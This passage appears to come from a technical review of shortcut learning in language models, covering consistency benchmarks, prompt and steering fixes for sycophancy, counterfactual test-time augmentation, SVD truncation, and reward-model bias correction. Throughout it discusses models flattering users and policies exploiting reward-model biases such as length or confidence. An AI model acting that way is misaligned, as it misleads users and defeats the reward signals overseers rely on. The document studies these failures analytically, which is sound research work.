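Asking a model to reason step by step before answering often helped on misleading pairs, but it also introduced some errors on the HANS pairs where the heuristic works. For Llama 3 70B, accuracy on misleading constituent pairs rose from 11.1% to 71.6%, while accuracy on constituent pairs where the heuristic works fell from 83.9% to 48.5%. The average still rose, from 47.5% to about 60%. On subsequence pairs, the same prompt lowered Llama 3 8B's average from 68.3% to 61.3%. GPT-4 gained 14 points on misleading constituent pairs with almost no loss on the other constituent pairs, but lost 12 points on misleading subsequence pairs.

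### High accuracy and consistency in current models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models in November 2026 on questions that people find easy. The 544 questions form 136 families of four. The questions in a family need the same skill but differ in details such as names, clause order or the layout of a picture.

Each model answered every question six times. If it was right $c$ times, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

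$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries, its single-try accuracy is 83%, but the estimated chance that four tries are all correct is only one third. The family score multiplies these chances across the family's four questions, so it estimates how often all 16 answers would be correct.

| Model | Single try | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|
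| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points when scored on a single try, but by 29 points when scored on whole families of questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from questions a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time.

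A model can be inconsistent without relying on shortcuts. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image, such as miscounting objects. In another 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of an altered question or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. This is close to a shortcut, because the riddle's wording predicts the usual answer but doesn't determine the answer to the new version. Wrong answers made up about 9% of all answers, so errors of this kind made up less than 1% of the total.

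That figure isn't an estimate of how often the models use shortcuts in ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and they relied on a language model to classify the errors. Unlike HANS, their question set wasn't built to reverse particular shortcuts.

Some details seem to mislead many models at once. In one family of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions produced 11 failures in total. Editing that question one detail at a time could show what misleads the models.

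More reasoning helped mainly with text and symbols. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. These scores combine all kinds of error, so they don't show whether reasoning makes a model less likely to answer the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked.

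### Shortcuts learned while training agents and reasoning models

Training a model to act can create shortcuts that pretraining did not. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning to choose between a web search and a Python interpreter. During training, factual questions came with a pair of empty answer tags and usually required a search, while math questions required Python. The agent learned the right tool for each kind of question, but when the researchers later added the tags to a math question, it searched the web instead of running code.

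*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines a similar test for models that write out their reasoning. The researchers put a hint in the prompt, then remove it. If the answer is right with the hint and wrong without it, they count the reasoning as a shortcut, even if the written steps look plausible. In another version, the program that checks answers during training rewards an irrelevant feature. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes this faulty checker but fails a sound one.

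In the hint test, the researchers should compare a model's accuracy over many runs with the hint and many without it. A model that answers a question correctly half the time could easily be right once with the hint and wrong once without it, even if it ignores the hint.

### Telling a model to ignore a shortcut

The simplest mitigation for a large language model is to name the shortcut in the prompt and tell the model not to use it. Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beacon* for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users instead of giving them the best answer. They gave models 75 questions, each with one well-reasoned answer and one sycophantic answer, and asked which answer showed stronger reasoning. The shortcut here is agreeable wording, and the core feature is quality of reasoning.

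When a model's choice differed from the human label, the model classified its own error. The main types were emotional framing (preferring comfort to analysis), hedging (preferring an answer that avoids disagreement) and tone penalty (preferring politeness to substance). The researchers then gave each model an instruction to avoid its most common errors and repeated the test.

When Llama 3.1 8B was instructed to penalize emotional framing, its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 78.67%, and the share of its errors attributed to emotional framing rose from 62.5% to 68.75%. The errors the instruction targeted roughly doubled, from five questions (6.7%) to 11 (14.7%). The count of five is inferred from the 62.5% share, which implies five of eight labeled errors. The model made nine errors before the instruction, so one apparently had no label.

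The same conversion from percentages to counts gives these results for five of the models:

| Model | Main target of the instruction | All errors | Emotional framing | Hedging | Tone penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Emotional framing | 9 → 16 | 5 → 11 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Hedging | 5 → 29 | 1 → 6 | 3 → 8 | 1 → 15 |
| Command R+ | Hedging | 10 → 14 | 3 → 2 | 6 → 12 | 0 → 0 |
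| GPT-4o | Hedging and tone | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 2 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | Tone | 3 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 2 → 2 |

Pandey and colleagues call this a "whack-a-mole" effect and write that tone penalty "newly emerged" in Llama 3.1 8B. But tone penalty already made up 37.5% of labeled errors in their baseline results, so no new type of error appeared. The counts show that the instructions mostly failed, since the targeted errors usually increased or stayed the same.

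Gemma 2 27B's results are closer to displacement, because most of its additional errors were of types the instruction did not mainly target. The instruction was to reward conviction and directness. Effusively agreeable answers also state a clear position, so the instruction may have made flattery look better. But hedging errors increased too, so one weakness did not replace another.

Two problems limit this evidence. The baseline prompt printed in the paper already tells models to resist polite and comforting answers, so the experiment may compare two sets of instructions instead of testing the effect of adding instructions. Some of the human labels are also debatable. In one example, a user feels that they carry most of the emotional weight in a relationship, and the supposedly principled answer advises them to "try not to overanalyze". A model that chooses the other answer may not be making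 a mistake.

The same paper tests activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. For each layer, the researchers averaged the activity recorded on correct choices and subtracted the average for incorrect ones. They scaled this difference to a standard length and added it to the model's activity on new questions. On sets of 45 questions, errors fell from 15 to 11. Framing errors fell from seven to two, but hedging errors rose from four to seven.

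This looks more like displacement, but the researchers measured choices differently before and after steering. For the unsteered model, they used the preference stated in its output. For the steered model, they took the answer with the higher raw score averaged over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every score would change that average but none of the model's probabilities, so the average is a poor measure of preference.

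### Averaging predictions over edited inputs

An instruction leaves it to the model to ignore the shortcut. Counterfactual test-time augmentation (CTTA) instead varies the shortcut and averages the results. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, describe a procedure that needs no retraining:

1. Name the shortcut and list its possible values.
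2. Use an editor, which can be another language model, to write one version of the input for each value while leaving everything else alone.
3. Run the model on every version.
4. Take a weighted average of its predicted probabilities.

If $x_s$ is the version with shortcut value $s$, $p(x_s)$ the model's probability for the label on that version, and $w_s$ its weight, the final prediction is

$$f(x)=\sum_s w_s(x)\,p(x_s), \qquad \sum_s w_s(x)=1$$

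The original shortcut value no longer matters, as long as the edits are accurate and the weights don't depend on it.

The simplest choice is to weight every version equally. Matton and colleagues analyze this under the assumption used to justify product of experts, that the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. Let $f^*(x)$ be the best possible prediction without the shortcut. The model's log-odds on each version are then

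$$\log\frac{p(x_s)}{1-p(x_s)}=\log\frac{f^*(x)}{1-f^*(x)}+\log\frac{P(s\mid y=1)}{P(s\mid y=0)}$$

The last term is the same for every input, so equal weights rank inputs in the same order as $f^*$, although the probabilities can still be wrong.

One of their tasks is to judge whether a solution to a math problem is correct. The shortcut is a sentence in which the user calls the solution correct, calls it incorrect or is unsure. In training, "incorrect" accompanied 95% of wrong solutions and 5% of right ones. The other two opinions split the remaining cases evenly, so "unsure" was as strong a sign of a right solution as "correct" was. If a solution has a 20% chance of being right on its merits, the model would predict a probability of about 0.83 when the user says "correct" or is unsure, and about 0.01 when the user says "incorrect". The average over the three versions is 0.56, so the solution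 would rank below better ones but still count as correct at the usual cutoff of 0.5.

Another option is to weight each version by the probability the model assigns to its text. This gives the right probabilities if the model's estimates reflect the training data and the versions differ only in the shortcut. The Select-CTTA procedure uses these weights when three checks on unlabeled data suggest they are reliable and worth using, and equal weights otherwise.

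Matton and colleagues tested six Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. The second task was to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the shortcut. The table shows AUROC first without Select-CTTA and then with it. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

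| Task and training | Shortcut reversed | Shortcut uninformative | Shortcut as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, trained with the shortcut | 0.062 → 0.725 | 0.563 → 0.725 | 0.961 → 0.725 |
| Math, no extra training | 0.113 → 0.609 | 0.549 → 0.609 | 0.948 → 0.609 |
| Occupation, trained with the shortcut | 0.271 → 0.930 | 0.747 → 0.924 | 0.988 → 0.921 |
| Occupation, no extra training | 0.762 → 0.792 | 0.789 → 0.792 | 0.814 → 0.792 |

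Models with no extra training already followed the user's opinion so closely that reversing it lowered their AUROC to 0.113. CTTA removed that dependence, but their accuracy on the reversed test rose only from 27.8% to 56.5%, not much better than guessing. As in the experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, removing the shortcut showed how poorly the models did the task without it. On biographies, where the trained models could do the task, CTTA came close to the reversed-test score of models trained on balanced data, 0.938. The last column shows that CTTA lowers performance where the shortcut still works, because the model no longer uses it.

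CTTA requires someone to know the shortcut in advance, although a search like the one by Ravuru and Srivastava could suggest candidates. The editor must also be able to change the shortcut without altering the rest of the text. Opinion sentences are easy to replace, but the gender edits needed one language model to write them and another to check them. The paralegal test set contained only biographies that the editor had managed to rewrite.

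Matton and colleagues did not measure any untargeted shortcut or test on a new dataset. Both test sets came from the same sources as the training data, with only the link between shortcut and label changed. CTTA does not change the model's weights, so it can't teach the model to respond more strongly to something else. But a second shortcut, such as the length of a math solution, would remain in every edited version. That shortcut could decide more predictions once the user's opinion no longer counteracts it, as in the linear model of *Peel, Don't Whack*.

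### Truncating the fine-tuning update

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a particular task. If it taught the model a shortcut, removing part of the resulting change in the weights might remove the shortcut too. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, do this separately for each weight matrix. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and use singular value decomposition to write the difference as a sum of simple components:

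$$\Delta W=W_{\text{fine-tuned}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each component responds to one direction in its input, $v_i$, and produces output in one direction, $u_i$. Its strength is $\sigma_i$, and the components run from strongest to weakest. They keep the first $k$ and discard the rest, the tail:

$$\widetilde W=W_{\text{base}}+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

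The models receive no further training. The experiments tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B on CivilComments, MNLI, QQP and FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence. They measured the accuracy gap between examples where the shortcut works and examples where it misleads, using test sets with groups of equal size.

The gap shrank in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with at most 2 points of accuracy lost. The reductions ranged from 23% for Gemma on MNLI to 68% for the smallest Qwen model on CivilComments. The abstract describes the best result as a fivefold reduction, but 68% is about threefold, and fivefold would require 80%. Because the groups are equally large, a smaller gap with the same average accuracy means that the model lost about as much accuracy on the easier group as it gained on the harder one.

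Sun and Troitskii describe the method as label-free. The truncation itself needs no labels, but choosing the share of components to keep the way they did requires examples labeled by group. The best share varied from 5% to 20%, and they chose it by comparing accuracy and group gaps on the evaluation data. Because they also reported results on that data, the results are somewhat optimistic.

The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning stores broad task patterns in the strong components and less consistent patterns, including shortcuts, in the weak ones. Control experiments on CivilComments support the idea that it matters which components are kept. Keeping only the weakest made accuracy collapse faster than the gap shrank, and keeping random ones gave results in between. However, it takes 73% to 78% of the components to account for 90% of the update's total squared size, so keeping 5% to 20%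 discards most of what fine-tuning changed. The paper acknowledges that some of the improvement may come from returning the model partway to its original state.

In an artificial test, a model was fine-tuned on film reviews in which a marker appeared on every negative review and no positive one. On test reviews where the marker was uninformative, the fine-tuned model scored about 51%, compared with 88% for the original. Truncation to 5% of the components brought accuracy back to 87%. It worked here by undoing the fine-tuning, which helps only if the original model could already do the task.

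The experiments measured one shortcut per dataset and tested models only on datasets they had been fine-tuned on. For example, they did not test the truncated MNLI models on HANS or on a test of negation. Truncation doesn't target a named shortcut, so it could weaken several at once. But if the explanation is right, truncation would mostly remove weakly learned shortcuts and leave any shortcut strong enough to occupy the main components. Measuring the gaps for word overlap and negation in the same MNLI model, before and after truncation, would test this.

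## Removing one bias from a reward model

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would probably like them. If the reward model treats length as a sign of quality, the chatbot learns to write long answers. Many methods correct a reward model for one such bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that the chatbot may then exploit a different bias, and that the usual tests of a corrected reward model can't detect this shift.

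### How a reward model passes on its shortcuts

To build a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train the model to give the preferred answer a higher score. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted chance that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)$$

The chatbot, called the policy at this stage, then learns to write high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps it close to the reference policy, the model it started as. If training works perfectly, the policy writes each answer with probability

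$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of that penalty. With $\beta = 1$, adding 1 to an answer's score makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to the other answers.

Length, agreement with the user and a confident tone can all raise an answer's score without improving it. *Reward Bias Substitution* collects evidence for each. Findeis and colleagues (2025) found that choosing the longer answer matched about 57% of human choices in two preference datasets. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of what people prefer. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models scored the same answer higher when it came with a higher stated confidence.

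These features are not pure shortcuts, since a longer answer may contain more information. They are also related to one another. Language models can hedge and elaborate more when unsure, which makes their answers longer. Agreeable answers, in contrast, may be shorter. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyzes 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore unintentionally favor confident or agreeable answers.

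### An invented example

Suppose a policy writes four kinds of answer, in the invented proportions below. Its long answers are mostly hedged and its short ones mostly confident. All four kinds have the same reward until a correction subtracts 1 from the reward of every long answer. With $\beta = 1$, this multiplies the weight of each long answer by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. Dividing every weight by the new total makes the shares add up to one again.

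| Kind of answer | Share before | Weight after the penalty | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and hedged | 0.40 | 0.147 | 0.215 |
| Short and confident | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.585 |
| Long and confident | 0.10 | 0.037 | 0.054 |
| Short and hedged | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.146 |

The share of long answers falls from 0.50 to 0.27, as intended, but the share of confident answers rises from 0.50 to 0.64. Confidence rises because the policy writes more short answers, which are still confident 80% of the time, compared with 20% for long ones. The reward itself does not favor confidence. As in the linear model of image shortcuts, an untargeted feature can become more important without gaining weight.

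The result depends on the starting policy. If length and confidence were unrelated in its answers, the share of confident answers would stay at 0.50. If the proportions were reversed, so that long answers were more often confident than short ones, the same penalty would lower that share to 0.36.

### The correction and its possible outcomes

*Reward Bias Substitution* studies corrections that target one feature at a time. A developer first takes a fixed set of answers, here called the audit data, and estimates how strongly the reward depends on each measured feature. If $\phi_i$ is the value of feature $i$, a linear regression splits the reward into

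$$r = \sum_i g_i\,\phi_i + \text{remainder}$$

The correction then subtracts the part due to the targeted feature:

$$r' = r - g_i\,\phi_i$$

On the audit data, this correction sets the coefficient for the targeted feature to exactly zero and leaves the others unchanged, so a check on the same data always passes. But the policy then writes different text, and on that text the corrected reward may depend on length again, or more strongly on something else. The paper calls this the measurement-versus-optimization gap.

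The paper classifies the outcome by comparing a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. The classification depends on whether true quality changed and whether the average value of any other spurious feature changed.

| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
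| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Another label applies to corrections whose outcome depends on which audit data the developer used, for example whether people or a language model rated the answers.

Overcorrection can happen because the correction was too strong or because the feature was partly a sign of quality. A developer can find out which by testing the correction at several lower strengths. If any of them gives better answers than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed useful information.

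A change in either direction counts as substitution. A correction that lowered quality and made the policy less overconfident would therefore count as harmful substitution, even though no second bias had replaced the first. Displacement, as defined for classifiers, requires the other shortcut to gain influence.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To test for substitution in actual training, *Reward Bias Substitution* trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with a strong public reward model from Skywork. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward included a penalty for length:

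$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

The experiment used three settings, $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each. The $\lambda = 0$ setting has no penalty and serves as a control.

| Measure | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
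| TriviaQA accuracy (open-ended) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of stated confidence as a sign of a correct answer | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The strongest penalty made answers 17% shorter than in the control and left MMLU accuracy unchanged. But accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by 4. Training without the penalty left both close to where they started, so the penalty appears to have caused both changes, which someone who checked only length and MMLU would have missed.

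The paper classifies this as harmful substitution of confidence for length, but the evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for substitution. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points in the control and by 43 points with the strongest penalty, but most of that widening came from lower accuracy. The paper measured confidence as the probability the model states for a trivia answer, which may differ from a confident tone in the answers it learned to write. It also did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence had a larger effect on the penalized policies. A suitable test, which the paper suggests, would relate reward to stated confidence among answers to the same prompt while controlling for length.

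The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain too. At $\lambda = 8$, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 29% to 52%. Each run was tested on 1,000 questions, so the choice of questions would explain only a few points of that range. The rest must come from large differences between the four runs. At $\lambda = 4$, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance.

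Agreement did not increase significantly, although the Reddit data had suggested that shorter answers go with more endorsement. A correlation between two features in existing text is therefore weak evidence of how training will change a policy. The experiment also covers only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

### What audit data can't show

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that a more thorough audit cannot always replace training a policy, even if the developer knows the original reward, the corrected reward, every feature and the true quality of every answer in the audit data.

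The proof gives each answer three features, which can stand for length, confidence and true quality. The original reward is their sum, and the correction removes length. All three features are independent in the audit data. The proof then considers four reference policies that differ in how length correlates with the other two. The features follow normal distributions with a variance of 1, so the correction changes the policy's average for each feature by

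$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\text{correlation of feature } j \text{ with length}}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, and 0.1 as the small positive correlation the proof needs in one case, the outcomes are:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
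| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit data and both rewards are the same in all four rows, so any score computed from them is also the same and cannot distinguish the outcomes. Average confidence falls in the substitution row, but this counts as substitution under the broad definition. If length and confidence had a correlation of −0.5 instead, confidence would rise and the proof would still hold.

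The argument holds only if the audit data don't come from the reference policy. If they come from that policy, a developer who knows $\beta$ can estimate what the trained policy will write by reweighting the audited answers, as in the invented example. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the reference policy rarely produces.

The theorem shows that an audit can miss the difference, but it doesn't show that audits are usually uninformative. Wen and colleagues (2025), whose results the paper cites, trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. A reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark predicted fairly well how highly the other reward models scored the resulting policies. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward model was used to select the best of several answers and 0.61 when it was used to train a policy.

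Benchmarks that only check which answer scores higher also miss changes in the scale of the rewards. Halving every score leaves all the rankings unchanged but affects training in the same way as doubling $\beta$. A correction can change the scale as a side effect, so a policy trained with the corrected reward model may behave differently even if the reward model ranks every pair as before.

A second theorem gives a sufficient test. The developer trains one policy on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, then measures quality and all the listed spurious features in the text each policy writes. The differences between the two policies show which cell of the outcome table applies. This is true almost by definition, because the test measures the quantities that define the outcomes.

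The theorem assumes that rewards and features are bounded, that no feature duplicates another, and that each can vary while the others stay fixed. It also requires a list of the spurious features and a way to measure true quality. In practice, no measured change is exactly zero, so the paper treats changes within sampling error as no change. Passing the test rules out substitution only among the listed features. The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and agreement, and repeating the test with two different reference policies.

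### Thirty published mitigations

*Reward Bias Substitution* applies this standard to 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training. None reports enough to establish successful mitigation. Twelve report better policies but do not fully measure the other spurious features. Thirteen either don't measure the correction's effect on policy quality or don't isolate it. In the remaining five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of them the evidence comes from re-tests in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

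In one of the five, Bu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on data balanced for length. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the resulting policy's answers in 25% of comparisons and its opponent's in 45%. The result could reflect overcorrection or substitution, and we can't tell which because nobody measured the other features.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, one of the twelve, is unusual in tracking refusals. When its corrected reward model selected among several answers, the selected answers refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than those selected by the uncorrected model. Its policies did better on a general benchmark, so any substitution there was small compared with the gain, at least among the features it measured.

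The survey classifies what papers reported, so it can't show how often substitution happens. A correction may have worked perfectly even if its developers never measured confidence.

### Biases that a linear fix can reduce

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, report more success correcting some biases than others. They tested four recent, highly ranked reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa. For each bias they tried to correct, they looked for a corresponding direction in the reward model's final representation and deleted it.

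To find the direction for length, for example, they subtracted the average representation of concise correct answers from that of wordy correct answers. They deleted the direction as in amnesic probing, but added a setting $\alpha$ that controls how much of it is removed, with $\alpha = 1$ removing it completely.

| Bias | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The DeBERTa model favored wordy answers, and several newer ones penalized them | The difference shrank |
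| Hedging | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed uncertainty | The penalty shrank in all five models |
| Position of an answer in a list | Preferences varied by 2% to 28% with position | The variation shrank in three models |
| Agreement with the user | Models endorsed a user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, on questions they could otherwise get right | Harmful agreement did not fall without a loss of helpful agreement or another cost |

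The newer models' bias against wordy answers seems to be an overcorrection. Their developers had selected training data to remove the bias toward long answers, and some of the models then scored concise wrong answers above wordy correct ones.

Fein and colleagues also found a bias toward or against the writing styles of particular language models. The bias was weak on average, but correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual styles. They classify style and agreement as too entangled with useful information for a simple linear fix.

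Even for the simpler biases, the right strength $\alpha$ varied between models. A calibration test measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for high or low stated confidence and whether the answer was correct. With $\alpha = 1$, this correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where the deleted direction had evidently carried useful information. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the first model's correlation dropped to almost zero.

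Removing the length, position and hedging biases together lowered accuracy only slightly on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The paper describes this as no significant loss because the drop is within five points, which is a generous margin.

Fein and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected rewards. They came closest with best-of-64 selection, in which a language model writes 64 answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. This lets the reward model influence the output, but the language model doesn't learn to exploit it.

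*Reward Bias Substitution* uses the same setup to compare the linear fix with a calibration method from Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), which fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across all answers to general prompts, the calibration reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 on average. But best-of-64 selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12.

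The table gives the within-prompt correlations, followed by length-adjusted win rates against the answers the uncorrected reward model chose. A win rate of 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After linear fix | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, linear fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
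| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The linear fix weakened the length correlation in every model and improved the chosen answers in four of the five. The calibration improved the chosen answers in two models and made them worse in two. On grade-school math problems, average accuracy was 62.1% without a correction, 62.8% with the linear fix and 61.2% with the calibration.

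The within-prompt correlation is a more relevant check than the overall one, but it didn't predict the results reliably either. The linear fix left almost no length correlation in the AllenAI model, yet that model had the lowest win rate in the table. The smallest Skywork model had the largest remaining correlation after calibration and still improved slightly. Neither test measured confidence or agreement in the chosen answers, so the losses could come from overcorrection or substitution.

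### Removing information about the bias

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, did train policies on their corrected reward. Their method, DIR, changes how the reward model learns instead of correcting it afterward. It aims to maximize

$$I(\text{preference};\,\text{answers})-\lambda\, I(\text{preference};\, b)$$

where $b$ records the bias, such as which answer in a pair is longer. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It also captures relationships that a linear correction would miss.

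Mutual information is hard to compute directly, so DIR trains a small classifier $q$ to predict $b$ from $h$, the difference between the reward model's representations of the two answers. For a batch of $B$ pairs, it then adds an estimate of the information to the reward model's loss:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_i\Big[\log q(b_i\mid h_i)-\frac{1}{B}\sum_j \log q(b_j\mid h_i)\Big]$$

The first term is large when the classifier can tell which answer is longer. The second term measures how well the same predictions fit labels from other pairs in the batch. If the representation contains no information about length, the two terms are equal on average and the estimate is zero.

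Li and colleagues used the resulting reward model to train two policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Each cell gives the result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first, then for an older Llama 3 model without preference training.

| Reward | Average of nine benchmarks | GSM8K (math) | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork's public reward model | 63.3% / 56.9% | 84.6% / 78.2% | 72.3% / 52.4% | 49.0% / 52.9% |
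| Fixed length penalty | 61.4% / 56.5% | 76.0% / 77.2% | 65.1% / 54.5% | 47.2% / 48.3% |
| DIR | 66.2% / 59.3% | 84.8% / 79.1% | 72.6% / 54.3% | 55.9% / 52.5% |

DIR raised the average for both policies, and on Llama-3.1 it produced shorter answers than the other methods in the comparison. Compared with Skywork's reward model, it raised TriviaQA accuracy by about 7 points for one policy and barely changed it for the other, so reducing length bias doesn't have to lower accuracy on open-ended questions. The fixed penalty lowered TriviaQA accuracy for both policies, and it lowered Llama-3.1's accuracy by about 9 points on GSM8K and 7 on MMLU. In the *Reward Bias Substitution* experiment, however, MMLU accuracy held steady. The side effects of a length penalty evidently vary with the policy and the reward.

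It is less clear that DIR's gains came from removing length bias. On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.53 with ordinary training to 0.47 with DIR. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, but the reduction was modest, and the benchmark results have no error bars.

The survey of 30 works lists DIR among those that don't isolate the effect on a policy. That understates the DIR experiments, which trained policies and measured their quality. However, the closest uncorrected comparison appears to be Skywork's public model rather than the same reward model trained without the extra term. The reported policy results include length but not confidence or agreement, so they can't rule out that one bias replaced another.

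Li and colleagues also applied DIR to agreement and formatting, but the main tests of these scored only the reward model. In one test, they added "Yes, you are right" to 40% of the training answers, mostly preferred ones, and then to the worse answer in each test pair. An ordinary reward model chose the better answer 82.6% of the time, and DIR raised this to 88.6%. In another test, an ordinary reward model preferred bold text to the same text without bold 89.0% of the time. DIR reduced this to 51.2%, close to the ideal of 50%. These are large improvements, but against simple planted patterns. Agreement in real answers takes many forms, and the linear fix could not separate it from useful information.

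### Recovering the features behind a preference

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden factors determine each prompt and answer, and that some of these factors vary with a measured shortcut such as length while others are independent of it. Their method tries to recover the independent factors and trains the reward model on those alone.

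The method provably recovers the factors that don't depend on the shortcut if the text uniquely determines the hidden factors and changing the shortcut visibly affects everything that depends on it. It recovers these factors as a group, possibly in a transformed form, which is enough for training a reward model.

A feature can vary with length and still be relevant to quality, though. Thorough answers tend to be longer, so the method could overcorrect by discarding information about thoroughness. It would also discard information about confidence if confidence varied with length in the training data, which could keep the reward model from relying on confidence instead of length. But a shortcut unrelated to length would stay in the representation, where the reward model could still use it.

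A second theorem uses ratings from several people to handle shortcuts that nobody has measured. It assumes that each person's reward is a linear function of some of the hidden factors, that every rater uses all the core factors, and that no spurious factor is common to all raters. The factors they all share are then the core ones. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor used by everyone would look the same as a core factor. This is a serious limitation for length and agreement, because many raters seem to favor both.

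Both guarantees apply to the reward model's representation, not to the text generated by a policy trained on its scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes the supporting experiments as small or synthetic and finds that none of them measures policy quality in isolation.
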